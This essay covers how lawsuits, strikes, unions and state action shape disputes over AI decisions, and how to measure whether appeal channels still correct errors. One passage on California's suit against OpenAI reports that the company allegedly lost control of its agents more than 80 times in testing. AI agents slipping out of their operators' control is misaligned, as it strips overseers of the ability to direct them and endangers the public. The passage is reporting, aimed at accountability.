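OpenAI's employees could defeat their company's board in 2023 because they could take jobs elsewhere. Most people who challenge an AI decision usually have alternatives too, though weaker ones. If a channel fails them, they may be able to sue, strike, resign, publish what they know, boycott a product or campaign for a new law. The decision-maker knows this, so these alternatives influence what it offers while the channel is still open.

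### How an alternative changes the offer

Suppose a software fault caused a delivery company to underpay 1,000 couriers by $600 each. If the couriers sue together, they have a 60% chance of recovering the full $600,000. The lawsuit would cost them $100,000 and the company $150,000.

On average, the company would lose 0.6 × $600,000 + $150,000 = $510,000 by going to court, so it should be willing to pay up to that much to avoid a trial. The couriers would net 0.6 × $600,000 − $100,000 = $260,000, so they should refuse anything less. A complaints desk that refunded each courier $400 would leave both sides better off than a lawsuit.

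Now suppose the contract requires each courier to take a separate claim to a private arbitrator. A claim is worth $360 on average, and most couriers would spend more than that in time and advice to pursue it, so very few file. If 20 do, and each case costs the company $2,000 in fees on top of the $360, it expects to lose 20 × $2,360 = $47,200. The most it should pay to settle with everyone has fallen by 91%, to about $47 per courier. The evidence against the software is as good as before, and the complaints desk may have the same staff and rules, but its managers have lost most of their financial reason to approve refunds.

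Real companies also worry about their reputation, and some managers will pay a debt because they owe it. The example assumes that the couriers would really sue. If a lawsuit cost them $400,000, they would lose money on average, and the company could ignore the threat. Piven and Cloward similarly claim that poor people win concessions while they can cause disruption. But a protest can badly hurt the protester while barely affecting the company. In 2025 an activist went on hunger strike for 30 days to demand that Anthropic pause its work on more general AI, and nobody reported any response from the company.

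### What happened in 43 disputes

Pi and colleagues looked for patterns in real disputes over AI. They searched a public database of AI incidents for words such as "protest", "lawsuit" and "strike", which gave 296 results, and added press reports and two earlier collections of 40 and 48 cases. After removing duplicates, they had 87 candidates. They kept only disputes in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable organization, and stopped at 43, when further cases added nothing new to their categories. One researcher coded every case, and two others each checked half.

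They sorted the organizations' responses into six kinds.

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | Character.AI argued that its chatbot's output was protected speech, not a product |
| Denying or playing down harm | An executive at an eating disorders charity accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot |
| Restricting challenges | The German state of Hesse defended its police data system with a law that a court later struck down |
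| Justifying the algorithm | Arkansas officials called their home-care algorithm "much more objective" than human assessors |
| Avoiding scrutiny | Houston's school district cited trade secrets when teachers asked how software had scored them |
| Conceding a little, or delaying | Amazon appealed a €32 million French fine for monitoring workers and kept up the practice in the meantime |

Five factors seemed to shape the outcomes. Challengers did better when they could show a concrete harm and who had caused it, and when they had allies and publicity. It helped if the organization could give way easily, usually because it had another system ready. Challengers also needed someone with the power to enforce a result. Finally, it mattered how they framed the dispute, since a complaint about one person's case tends to get a remedy only for that person.

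Pi and colleagues argue that strength in one factor can't make up for weakness in another. They compare two disputes in which the challengers had allies and good evidence. Authors sued Anthropic in an American court over pirated books, and the company agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files. European regulators fined Clearview AI €95.7 million over its use of people's photographs, but the company has largely avoided paying by arguing that it has no presence in Europe.

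They also found that the most important factor changes during a dispute. Early on, challengers need to prove who caused the harm. After they win, enforcement matters most. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the dispute over Idaho's care budgets, the enforcement stage has lasted longer than it took to reach the settlement. Wins can also weaken over time. San Francisco banned its own agencies from using face recognition in 2019. A 2024 lawsuit accused the police of evading the ban by having others run searches for them, and voters loosened the rules on police surveillance that year.

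Organizations abandoned the disputed system in 16 of the 43 cases, by the study's own coding, but this isn't a success rate for challenges in general. Pi and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on public sources, so they mostly found disputes that reached a court or the news. A claimant who gave up after one unanswered letter wouldn't appear. The two earlier collections also included research on organizations that had stopped using an algorithm, which probably raised the count. Because the researchers knew how each dispute had ended when they looked for reasons, the five factors are more useful as a checklist for challengers than for predicting who will win.

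### Exam grades and metro cameras

In August 2020 England's exam regulator used an algorithm to set grades for A-levels, the exams that decide most university places, because the pandemic had stopped students from sitting them. The algorithm lowered nearly 40% of the grades teachers had proposed, and state schools suffered most. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, called the system "robust". Students protested and threatened to sue, and four days after the results came out, the government went back to the teachers' grades.

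Opponents of face recognition in São Paulo's metro have been contesting it since 2022 but have not got it removed. Mendonca (2024), whose thesis draws on the court file, reports that the metro company agreed to pay R$58.6 million for a new monitoring system with about 5,000 cameras, around 600 of which would have face recognition. Public defenders and three civil society groups sued. According to the judge's order (Thomé, 2022), they asked her to suspend the collection of passengers' biometric data immediately.

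Thomé suspended the use of face recognition on 22 March 2022. But she let the company keep installing the equipment because it had already invested so much, The Rio Times reported. In October an appeal court lifted the suspension. Pi and colleagues say the court relied on an exemption for public security in Brazil's data protection law. *Prefeitura suspende contratação do Sistema Smart Sampa* (Palhares and Villela, 2023) quotes the ruling, in which the court found that the plaintiffs hadn't shown urgency or a risk of serious harm that would be hard to repair. In 2024 the case was still waiting for expert evidence. The supplier has since confirmed that the software is running in the control centre for one of the busiest lines, according to Ventas de Seguridad's *Metro de São Paulo deploys ISS brand facial recognition solution*.

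The English students were all harmed on the same day, everyone knew who had caused it, and the government already had the teachers' grades. In São Paulo, nobody could yet point to a passenger whom the cameras had wrongly identified, so the plaintiffs had to argue from likely errors. The authorities also said that giving up the system would cost more than keeping it. The company could have kept all 5,000 cameras and left the face recognition off, which weakens that argument.

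The two disputes differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered, but a second case from São Paulo's metro is a closer comparison. The private operator of another line, ViaQuatro, had put cameras in advertising screens to read passengers' reactions. Idec, a consumer group that was also a plaintiff in the other case, sued with the state's public defenders. The courts ordered ViaQuatro to stop, and Idec (2023) reports that an appeal court raised the penalty fivefold, to R$500,000. ViaQuatro had already filmed people, couldn't claim to be catching criminals, and lost little by switching the cameras off.

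The plaintiffs in the first case had obtained the documents behind the tender through an earlier lawsuit. The metro company wrote a data protection assessment only after the plaintiffs sued over the cameras, and the judge sealed it at the company's request.

### Two contracts at Google

Google's staff learned in March 2018 that the company was helping the US military analyse drone footage under Project Maven. More than 4,000 signed a petition against the work, and several resigned. In June Google announced that it wouldn't renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

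In 2021, Google and Amazon signed a $1.2 billion contract for Project Nimbus, which provides cloud computing to the Israeli government. The contract rules out ending the service because of a boycott. Hundreds of workers have since protested against the deal. In terms of the courier example, the workers can still make the contract unpleasant for Google, but Google will put up with more unpleasantness because it has made giving in far more expensive.

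The contract terms probably don't explain the whole difference. Google let the Maven contract expire rather than breaking it, so a ban on withdrawal wouldn't have stopped it. Nimbus was also a much larger deal with fewer open opponents, and Google had become more willing to punish protest. It dismissed dozens of employees after sit-ins over Nimbus in April 2024, and staff at other companies may draw similar conclusions from OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers.

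The Maven victory was also partly temporary, since Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025. Employees who want a more durable result might ask for a say before the company signs a contract. For example, a company could require its board to approve any contract that gives up the right to suspend service, and tell staff when the board approves one.

### Terms that close off the alternatives

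*Compulsory arbitration* is a contract term that makes people take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. It often comes with a ban on group claims. OpenAI's terms, for instance, are meant to send users' disputes to individual arbitration. The US Supreme Court has mostly enforced such terms, against consumers in 2011 and employees in 2018.

The law limits forced arbitration in some cases. Since 2022, Americans who allege sexual harassment or assault have been able to go to court even if their contract requires arbitration. The federal arbitration law also exempts many transport workers, although courts disagree about local couriers. In 2002, the US Supreme Court held that a worker's arbitration agreement doesn't bind a government agency, because the agency never signed it. In the European Union, courts can strike out a term that forces consumers into arbitration if they find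 it unfair.

American lawyers have also used companies' own arbitration terms against them by filing many individual claims at once. If all 1,000 couriers in the example did this, the company would expect to lose $2.36 million, more than four times the cost of the group lawsuit. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate more than 5,000 couriers' claims one by one, with about $9.5 million in fees. Some companies have since changed their terms so that such claims are handled in batches. In 2024 a federal appeals court refused to enforce the version used by the ticket seller Live Nation.

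*Non-disclosure agreements* make it harder to publish and for the next challenger to find evidence. In Peculiar, Missouri, such agreements stopped elected officials from telling residents about a proposed $1.5 billion data centre. Residents found out anyway and got campaign materials from a woman in Indiana who had helped defeat a similar project. In October 2024 the town's board removed data centres from its list of permitted land uses.

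A 2016 federal law protects people who give trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. California bars settlements from hiding the facts of a workplace discrimination claim filed with a court or agency, although the amount can stay secret. Someone who settled such a claim over a biased hiring tool could therefore warn other applicants. Neither law would protect an engineer who told a journalist about a dangerous but lawful test.

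A duty to *exhaust* internal appeals requires people to finish the organization's own procedure before they can sue. This is useful because many mistakes need only a second look, and the appeal leaves a record for the court. But it also lets the organization decide how long people must wait. American courts often don't require exhaustion when someone sues state officials for violating federal rights. European users can take a platform to court at any stage, even after starting a case with an outside dispute body.

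The most useful limit comes from American prison law, where the challengers are very weak. Prisoners must use the prison's grievance procedure before suing, but only if it is available. In *Ross v. Blake* (2016), the Supreme Court said a procedure is unavailable if officials can't or consistently won't give any relief, if the rules are so confusing that no ordinary prisoner could use them, or if officials block complaints through trickery or threats. AI law could adopt the same test for any appeal that people have to complete before suing. A company could then no longer use appeals that never succeed to delay lawsuits.

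### Acting together

Group claims make small losses worth pursuing. In 2025 an American court gave preliminary approval for job applicants across the country to join the age discrimination claim against Workday. Few of them could have afforded to sue over one rejected application, or known that the software was treating other people the same way. Group claims also create a conflict of interest, because the lawyers may prefer a quick settlement with a large fee, so American courts have to approve class settlements. The scope of a settlement matters too. Anthropic's settlement with book authors covers only past conduct, so they can still sue over what its models produce in future.

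The São Paulo plaintiffs brought a representative claim, so they didn't need a passenger whom the cameras had misidentified. Since 2023, approved consumer groups in the EU have been able to seek orders and compensation for many consumers at once, and the AI Act is among the laws they can enforce. These actions could help people whose refusal letters never mention software, but they cover people only as consumers, so a rejected job applicant would usually need another route.

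Unions can negotiate rules before anyone suffers a loss. The Writers Guild of America struck for nearly five months in 2023 and won a contract under which film studios can't require writers to use AI and must tell them when material they receive is AI-generated. Unions can also sue. Houston's teachers went to court over the secret software that scored them, arguing that they couldn't challenge their scores without being able to check them. In 2017 the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they had no way to challenge.

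A union contract has an advantage over a company's promise because the union can enforce it and the company can't rewrite it alone. But the contract expires, and the union then needs enough members willing to strike again.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

A state can sue when the people at risk have no contract with the company and may not know they are at risk. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. As Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Bonta argues that OpenAI is a "public nuisance", a legal term for something that endangers the public. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

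*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta investigated before suing and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that OpenAI allegedly told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the lawsuit, the company answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. If that is true, even a state that can legally demand documents got little more than the public did. By suing, Bonta can ask a judge to order the documents' release, as the plaintiffs did in the nH Predict case.

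OpenAI replies that Bonta has singled it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. It also says it has cooperated with him, published independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

A lawsuit can have an effect before it ends. Families sued Character.AI after a 14-year-old user's suicide, and before any of the cases was over, the company announced that it would stop open-ended chats for under-18s. OpenAI may likewise make changes that a judge would otherwise order. But if it makes them in a private settlement, outsiders won't learn much about the 80 incidents, so California should insist on publishing as much as it safely can.

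### When pressure does harm

Outside pressure can make an organization defensive. If any internal warning may end up as evidence in court, managers have a reason to discourage staff from writing warnings down. A company might also stop inviting outside investigators, because a hostile lawyer could use their reports to start building a case.

Hospitals have the same problem with malpractice lawsuits. In 2001, the University of Michigan's hospitals began to investigate medical errors, disclose them to patients and offer compensation, while patients kept the right to sue. Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 a month per 100,000 patient visits. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the policy may not explain the whole drop, but admitting errors didn't cause the surge in lawsuits that hospitals might have feared. AI law could encourage the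 same behaviour by reducing penalties for companies that report an incident early and compensate the people it harmed. Penalties for hiding an incident would have to stay high, or companies would gain little by reporting.

Pressure also works best for people who are already organized. In December 2020 Stanford's hospitals used an algorithm to distribute their first COVID-19 vaccines, and it allocated only seven of the first 5,000 doses to junior doctors, many of whom were treating patients. The doctors protested, and the hospitals dropped the algorithm within days. Giving way was easier because Stanford could choose recipients by hand, but the hospitals would also have been hard to run without those doctors. In the Argentine province of Salta, critics have objected since 2018 to software that predicts which girls will become pregnant, saying that it profiles poor and Indigenous girls. Pi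 and colleagues list that dispute as unresolved.

A well-organized group can also be wrong, or win at someone else's expense. New Zealand's health service used a tool that gave some weight to ethnicity when ranking patients for surgery, to make up for unequal treatment. After a political and public backlash, it dropped the tool in 2024, even though a review had found it ethically justifiable. Patients who would have moved up the list lost that advantage, and they were probably too scattered and too ill to organize a campaign.

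Taking away the right to sue or strike wouldn't fix this, because well-connected groups could still call a minister. It would be better to pay for lawyers and advocates for people who can't organize, and to give everyone affected the same remedy that the loudest group wins. Before an agency drops a system under pressure, it should also publish who would gain and who would lose, so that people like the New Zealand patients can object.

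## Measuring whether a channel still changes decisions

Lawyers, unions and regulators can press an organization harder if they can show that its appeals office or reporting line has stopped changing anything. The figures organizations usually publish, such as the number of complaints and the reversal rate, are poor evidence either way.

### What a reversal rate can mean

In June 2024, 19 Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 95% of their refusals to pay for a skilled nursing facility when patients or their doctors appealed. Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* puts UnitedHealth's rate at 99.7%. These rates alone don't show that the appeals process was fair. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS) concluded that some patients had initially been refused care they needed, and worried about the 82% of refusals that nobody appealed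 (HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026)).

As with Medicare Advantage refusals in general, we can't tell from the reversal rate how many of those refusals were wrong. Appeals may have corrected most of the wrong refusals or fewer than a fifth.

A high reversal rate may even come partly from a good safeguard. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a refusal, the case automatically goes to outside review, which gives the insurer a reason to look carefully first. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the largest insurers reversed 67% of appealed non-urgent refusals in Medicare Advantage, compared with 47% in privately run Medicaid plans and 43% in the federal insurance marketplace, where outside review isn't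 automatic.

Low reversal rates are no easier to interpret. The same 19 insurers reversed only 36% of appealed refusals for long-term acute care hospitals, which treat very sick patients for weeks. One of them, CVS, had refused 80% of such requests (Henry's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*). Most of the refusals may have been right, or the insurers may defend refusals of expensive care more stubbornly. An average across all services would hide the difference between 36% and 95%. LeadingAge, an association of care providers, asked for the investigation because earlier figures, which combined all services, didn't match its members' experience (LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*).

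Few complaints may mean that people are satisfied, that they have heard that nobody answers, or that their calls go to the wrong office, as with calls about hiring tools in New York City. An insurer's report that it approved 0% of appeals can also be ambiguous because, as KFF points out, the insurer doesn't have to disclose whether it received any.

### Two cities with the same reversal rate

Suppose two cities, Alder and Birch, use software to decide who gets a heating grant. For simplicity, assume that everyone who wins an appeal was owed the grant.

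| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals in a year | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Appeals | 1,000 | 200 |
| Successful appeals | 600 | 120 |
| **Reversal rate** | **60%** | **60%** |
| **Wrong refusals corrected** | **60%** | **3%** |

Alder's staff find that nearly all of the 600 successful appeals arose because the software counts a lodger's wages as the applicant's income. The city fixes this fault, which reduces the number of wrong refusals. Because Birch's council sees that 60% of appeals succeed, it decides that applicants are well protected and starts using the same software for rent support, which spreads the wrong refusals to that programme.

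The next year, Alder makes only 200 wrong refusals. People have heard that appeals work, so 500 appeal. Only the 120 who were owed a grant win. Alder's reversal rate falls to 24%, while Birch's stays at 60%. A newspaper that ranked the cities by reversal rate would put Birch first.

### Better measures

The share of wrong decisions corrected would have told the two cities apart. To estimate it, a city can draw a random sample of the refusals that still stand, nearly all of which nobody appealed, and have independent experts decide them afresh. If *K* appeals succeeded, *U* refusals still stand, and the experts find *e* errors in a sample of *m*, the share corrected is

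*r* = *K* / (*K* + *U* × *e*/*m*)

In its first year, Birch has 9,880 refusals still standing. If the experts find 157 errors in a sample of 400, about 3,878 of those refusals are wrong, and *r* is 120 / (120 + 3,878), or 3%. In Alder, 17 errors in 400 would give an *r* of 60%. Because the sample has so few errors, Alder's true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 70%, but even the low end is far above Birch's 3%.

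The HHS Office of Inspector General has done most of this for real refusals. Its *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) describes a random sample of 250 refusals that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts checked the eligible cases against Medicare's rules, and doctors read the medical records where the answer depended on medical need. The office estimated that 13% of the refusals were for care that met the rules. Someone who knew only that insurers had reversed about 75% of appealed refusals in 2014–16 might have guessed that most refusals were wrong.

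In 2018, insurers refused 1.5 million requests and reversed 86,193 of the refusals on appeal. If 13% of the refusals, or about 195,000, were wrong, appeals corrected at most 44% of the wrong ones. The true share is probably lower, because some appeals succeed only because they include a document the insurer hadn't seen.

Experts also need to agree beforehand on what counts as a wrong decision. One insurer in the sample refused a CT scan because the patient hadn't had an X-ray first, though Medicare's rules don't require one. Government guidance was too vague for the inspector general to tell whether insurers could add such a condition.

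The sample has to be random to show how often decisions go wrong overall. New York City's child welfare agency can review about 3,000 of its roughly 50,000 investigations a year, and a predictive model picks the ones where a child seems most at risk, according to the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026). That is a sensible way to protect children, but it can't show the overall error rate. If the agency used 300 of its 3,000 reviews on investigations picked at random from all 50,000 and found problems in 10% of them, it could estimate that the overall rate is about 7% to 14%.

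A city can also ask the people in its sample why they didn't appeal. The complaint figures don't distinguish someone who no longer needed the grant from someone whose neighbour appealed and never heard back.

*Time to remedy* runs from the wrong decision to the day the person gets what they were owed. An average over closed cases is misleading because it leaves out everyone who is still waiting. If 60 of 100 people get their money within 30 days and the other 40 are still unpaid after a year, the average for closed cases is under a month. A better figure is

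*R*(*t*) = people who got their remedy within *t* days / all the people owed one whose wrong decision is at least *t* days old

Here *R*(30) and *R*(365) are both 60%, which shows that anyone who didn't get paid in the first month didn't get paid at all.

The *system-change share* counts how often a ruling leads to a correction of the system:

*S* = rulings followed by a verified correction within six months / rulings that found a fault in the rule or software

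Rulings about one person's unusual circumstances don't belong in the denominator, because they give the organization nothing to fix. But a dispute over a small sum can reveal an error that affects many other cases. The inspector general also sampled unpaid bills, including one for $108 of physical therapy. The insurer's software had picked the wrong tax number for the provider, and the insurer found that the same error might have affected 163 other claims.

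To check whether a correction worked, the *recurrence ratio* compares how common the error is before and after:

*ρ* = errors of that kind per 1,000 decisions after the correction / the same figure before it

If the lodger error affected 90 in 1,000 of Alder's refusals before the correction and 9 in 1,000 afterwards, *ρ* is 0.1. If *ρ* stays near 1, the correction had little or no effect. Both figures should come from random samples of refusals rather than counts of appeals, which can also fall because people give up.

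Rates like these need a lot of cases, so an AI company whose staff file six formal objections a year should instead let an outsider read all six and check what happened to each release. The outsider could also pick a few releases that drew no objection and ask the models' testers, in confidence, whether they had doubts they kept to themselves.

### Planted test cases

A random sample shows how many errors remain, but not whether reviewers would have caught them on appeal. A tester can check this by submitting a *planted test case*, an ordinary-looking appeal or concern that contains a known error, and tracking what happens to it.

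In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, tested the office that enforces US wage laws. Its investigators posed as workers and employers and submitted ten invented complaints. The wage office handled one properly. It never entered five of them in its database, so its own complaint statistics couldn't have revealed the problem. It also failed to investigate a report that children were working with dangerous machinery in a meat-packing plant during school hours.

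Shops use mystery shoppers in much the same way, and some airport X-ray machines insert images of weapons into scans of real bags to check that screeners are paying attention. For AI decisions, the ICO's *Human review* suggests "mystery shopping" exercises that give reviewers deliberately misleading information when they disagree with the AI, to make sure their input is meaningful.

Testers should plant appeals against correct decisions as well as wrong ones. Suppose an appeals office grants 36 of 40 planted appeals against wrong refusals and 34 of 40 against correct refusals. Its reviewers approve nearly everything, but a test that used only wrong refusals would have made the office look excellent.

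A tester could check a dissent channel by asking an employee to report, as an exercise, that a safety test has no log. The tester would then see whether the company responds before the planned release, and would reveal the exercise before anyone postponed a real launch.

Planted cases start at the point of filing, so they can't show whether real people would find the form. Reviewers, whether human or AI, may also recognize an invented file and take more care than usual. Old cases with known answers and changed names are harder to spot.

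Security testing shows why testers need clear permission. In 2019 a county sheriff in Iowa arrested two testers whom the state's court administration had hired to break into a courthouse, because the county disputed the state's right to authorize the break-in. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. Tests can also be cruel, as when the web company GoDaddy tested its staff's alertness in December 2020 with a fake email offering a $650 holiday bonus. The company then apologized.

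A tester should never give a real person a wrong decision to see whether they appeal, or make up an accusation against a real colleague. Testers should plant few enough cases that genuine claimants don't wait longer. Staff should know that tests happen, though not when, and managers should use the results to fix problems in the office instead of punishing whoever opened the file.

### Finding the systems to measure

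Nobody can measure appeals against an AI system they don't know exists. An *AI inventory*, a list of the AI systems an organization uses, provides the total needed to calculate figures such as the share of systems that have never had a successful appeal.

New York City agencies must report each year any tool that uses AI or similar data analysis, helps make decisions about policy, and materially affects the public. For 2025, 19 of the 58 participating agencies reported 86 tools, up from 55 the year before (NYC Office of Technology and Innovation). The increase could reflect greater use of AI or more complete reporting.

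Agencies decide for themselves which tools meet the test. At a hearing recorded in citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports* (2024), a council member asked why the list omitted a tool state auditors had named, which finds defects in building facades. An official from the city's technology office replied that the choice was up to the Department of Buildings, and that the office accepts agencies' certification that they have complied. The department reported no tools for 2025 either. The facade tool may fail one of the three criteria, but the city's report doesn't explain why it is missing.

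Smart Cities Dive reports that a follow-up audit by State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli, published on 27 August 2026, found that New York City had only partly carried out the three recommendations from his 2023 audit and that its agencies weren't clearly reporting their use of AI. In City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*, DiNapoli says the city still lacks a complete inventory and a formal process for public concerns about AI. A lack of complaints about a listed tool therefore proves very little. A new city office to assess tools and handle complaints was due by June, but the city had announced little beyond a budget for six posts.

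New York State's list of AI programs has similar gaps. *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026) reports that 13 of about 100 state agencies disclosed 19 programs. The list omits face recognition that the motor vehicles department has used since 2010. The head of the state's technology office guessed that the list was "smaller than it should be".

Researchers can estimate how many tools an inventory misses by doing a second, independent search. Suppose a researcher finds 50 tools that meet the criteria in New York City's contracts, and 30 of them are among the 86 on the city's list. This suggests that the list covers about 60% of the tools and that the total is about 143. The real total is probably higher, because a well-known tool is more likely to turn up in both searches. Inventories should also record how many decisions each tool affects. New York City's entries give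 only a frequency, such as "daily" or "monthly", which isn't enough to calculate an appeal rate.

### How people game the figures

Once bonuses or legal protection depend on a figure, people will find ways to improve it without improving the channel. When English hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours, some left patients in ambulances outside so that the four hours wouldn't start. An agency could shorten its time to remedy by treating incomplete forms as never received, so that time should be measured from when the wrong decision was made.

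If an organization knows which files are in the sample, it can fix those files to raise the share of wrong decisions corrected. Some insurers reversed refusals after the inspector general asked for the records. Experts should therefore judge each file as it stood when they drew the sample. An agency could also concede hundreds of small claims and fight the expensive ones, so the share should be calculated by the money at stake as well as by the number of decisions.

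An agency can raise its system-change share by counting a reworded web page as a correction. The recurrence ratio would reveal this unless staff relabel the old error, so the same outside experts should classify errors before and after the claimed correction. Staff who spot a planted case may warn their colleagues. An agency can also produce a long inventory by listing its translation software while leaving out face recognition, so credit should depend on how many of the tools found in an independent search appear on the list.

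The organization has to supply the records, but an audit office or university team should draw the samples, judge the files and plant the tests. The evaluators' funding shouldn't depend on what they find, and they should publish counts as well as percentages. If each file takes 90 minutes, a sample of 400 is about four months' work for one person. Attaching penalties to only one or two of the measures also helps, because people then have little reason to distort the others.

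| Warning sign | Figure that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Most wrong decisions stand because nobody appeals | Share of wrong decisions corrected (*r*) |
| People have given up on the channel | Share of surveyed non-appellants who thought an appeal was pointless |
| Reviewers approve by default | Share of planted errors they catch |
| People win but don't get what they were owed | Share with a remedy after 30, 90 and 365 days, *R*(*t*) |
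| The organization pays individuals and keeps the fault | System-change share (*S*) |
| An announced correction hasn't worked | Recurrence ratio (*ρ*) near 1 |
| Some systems escape every count | Share of independently found systems that are on the inventory |
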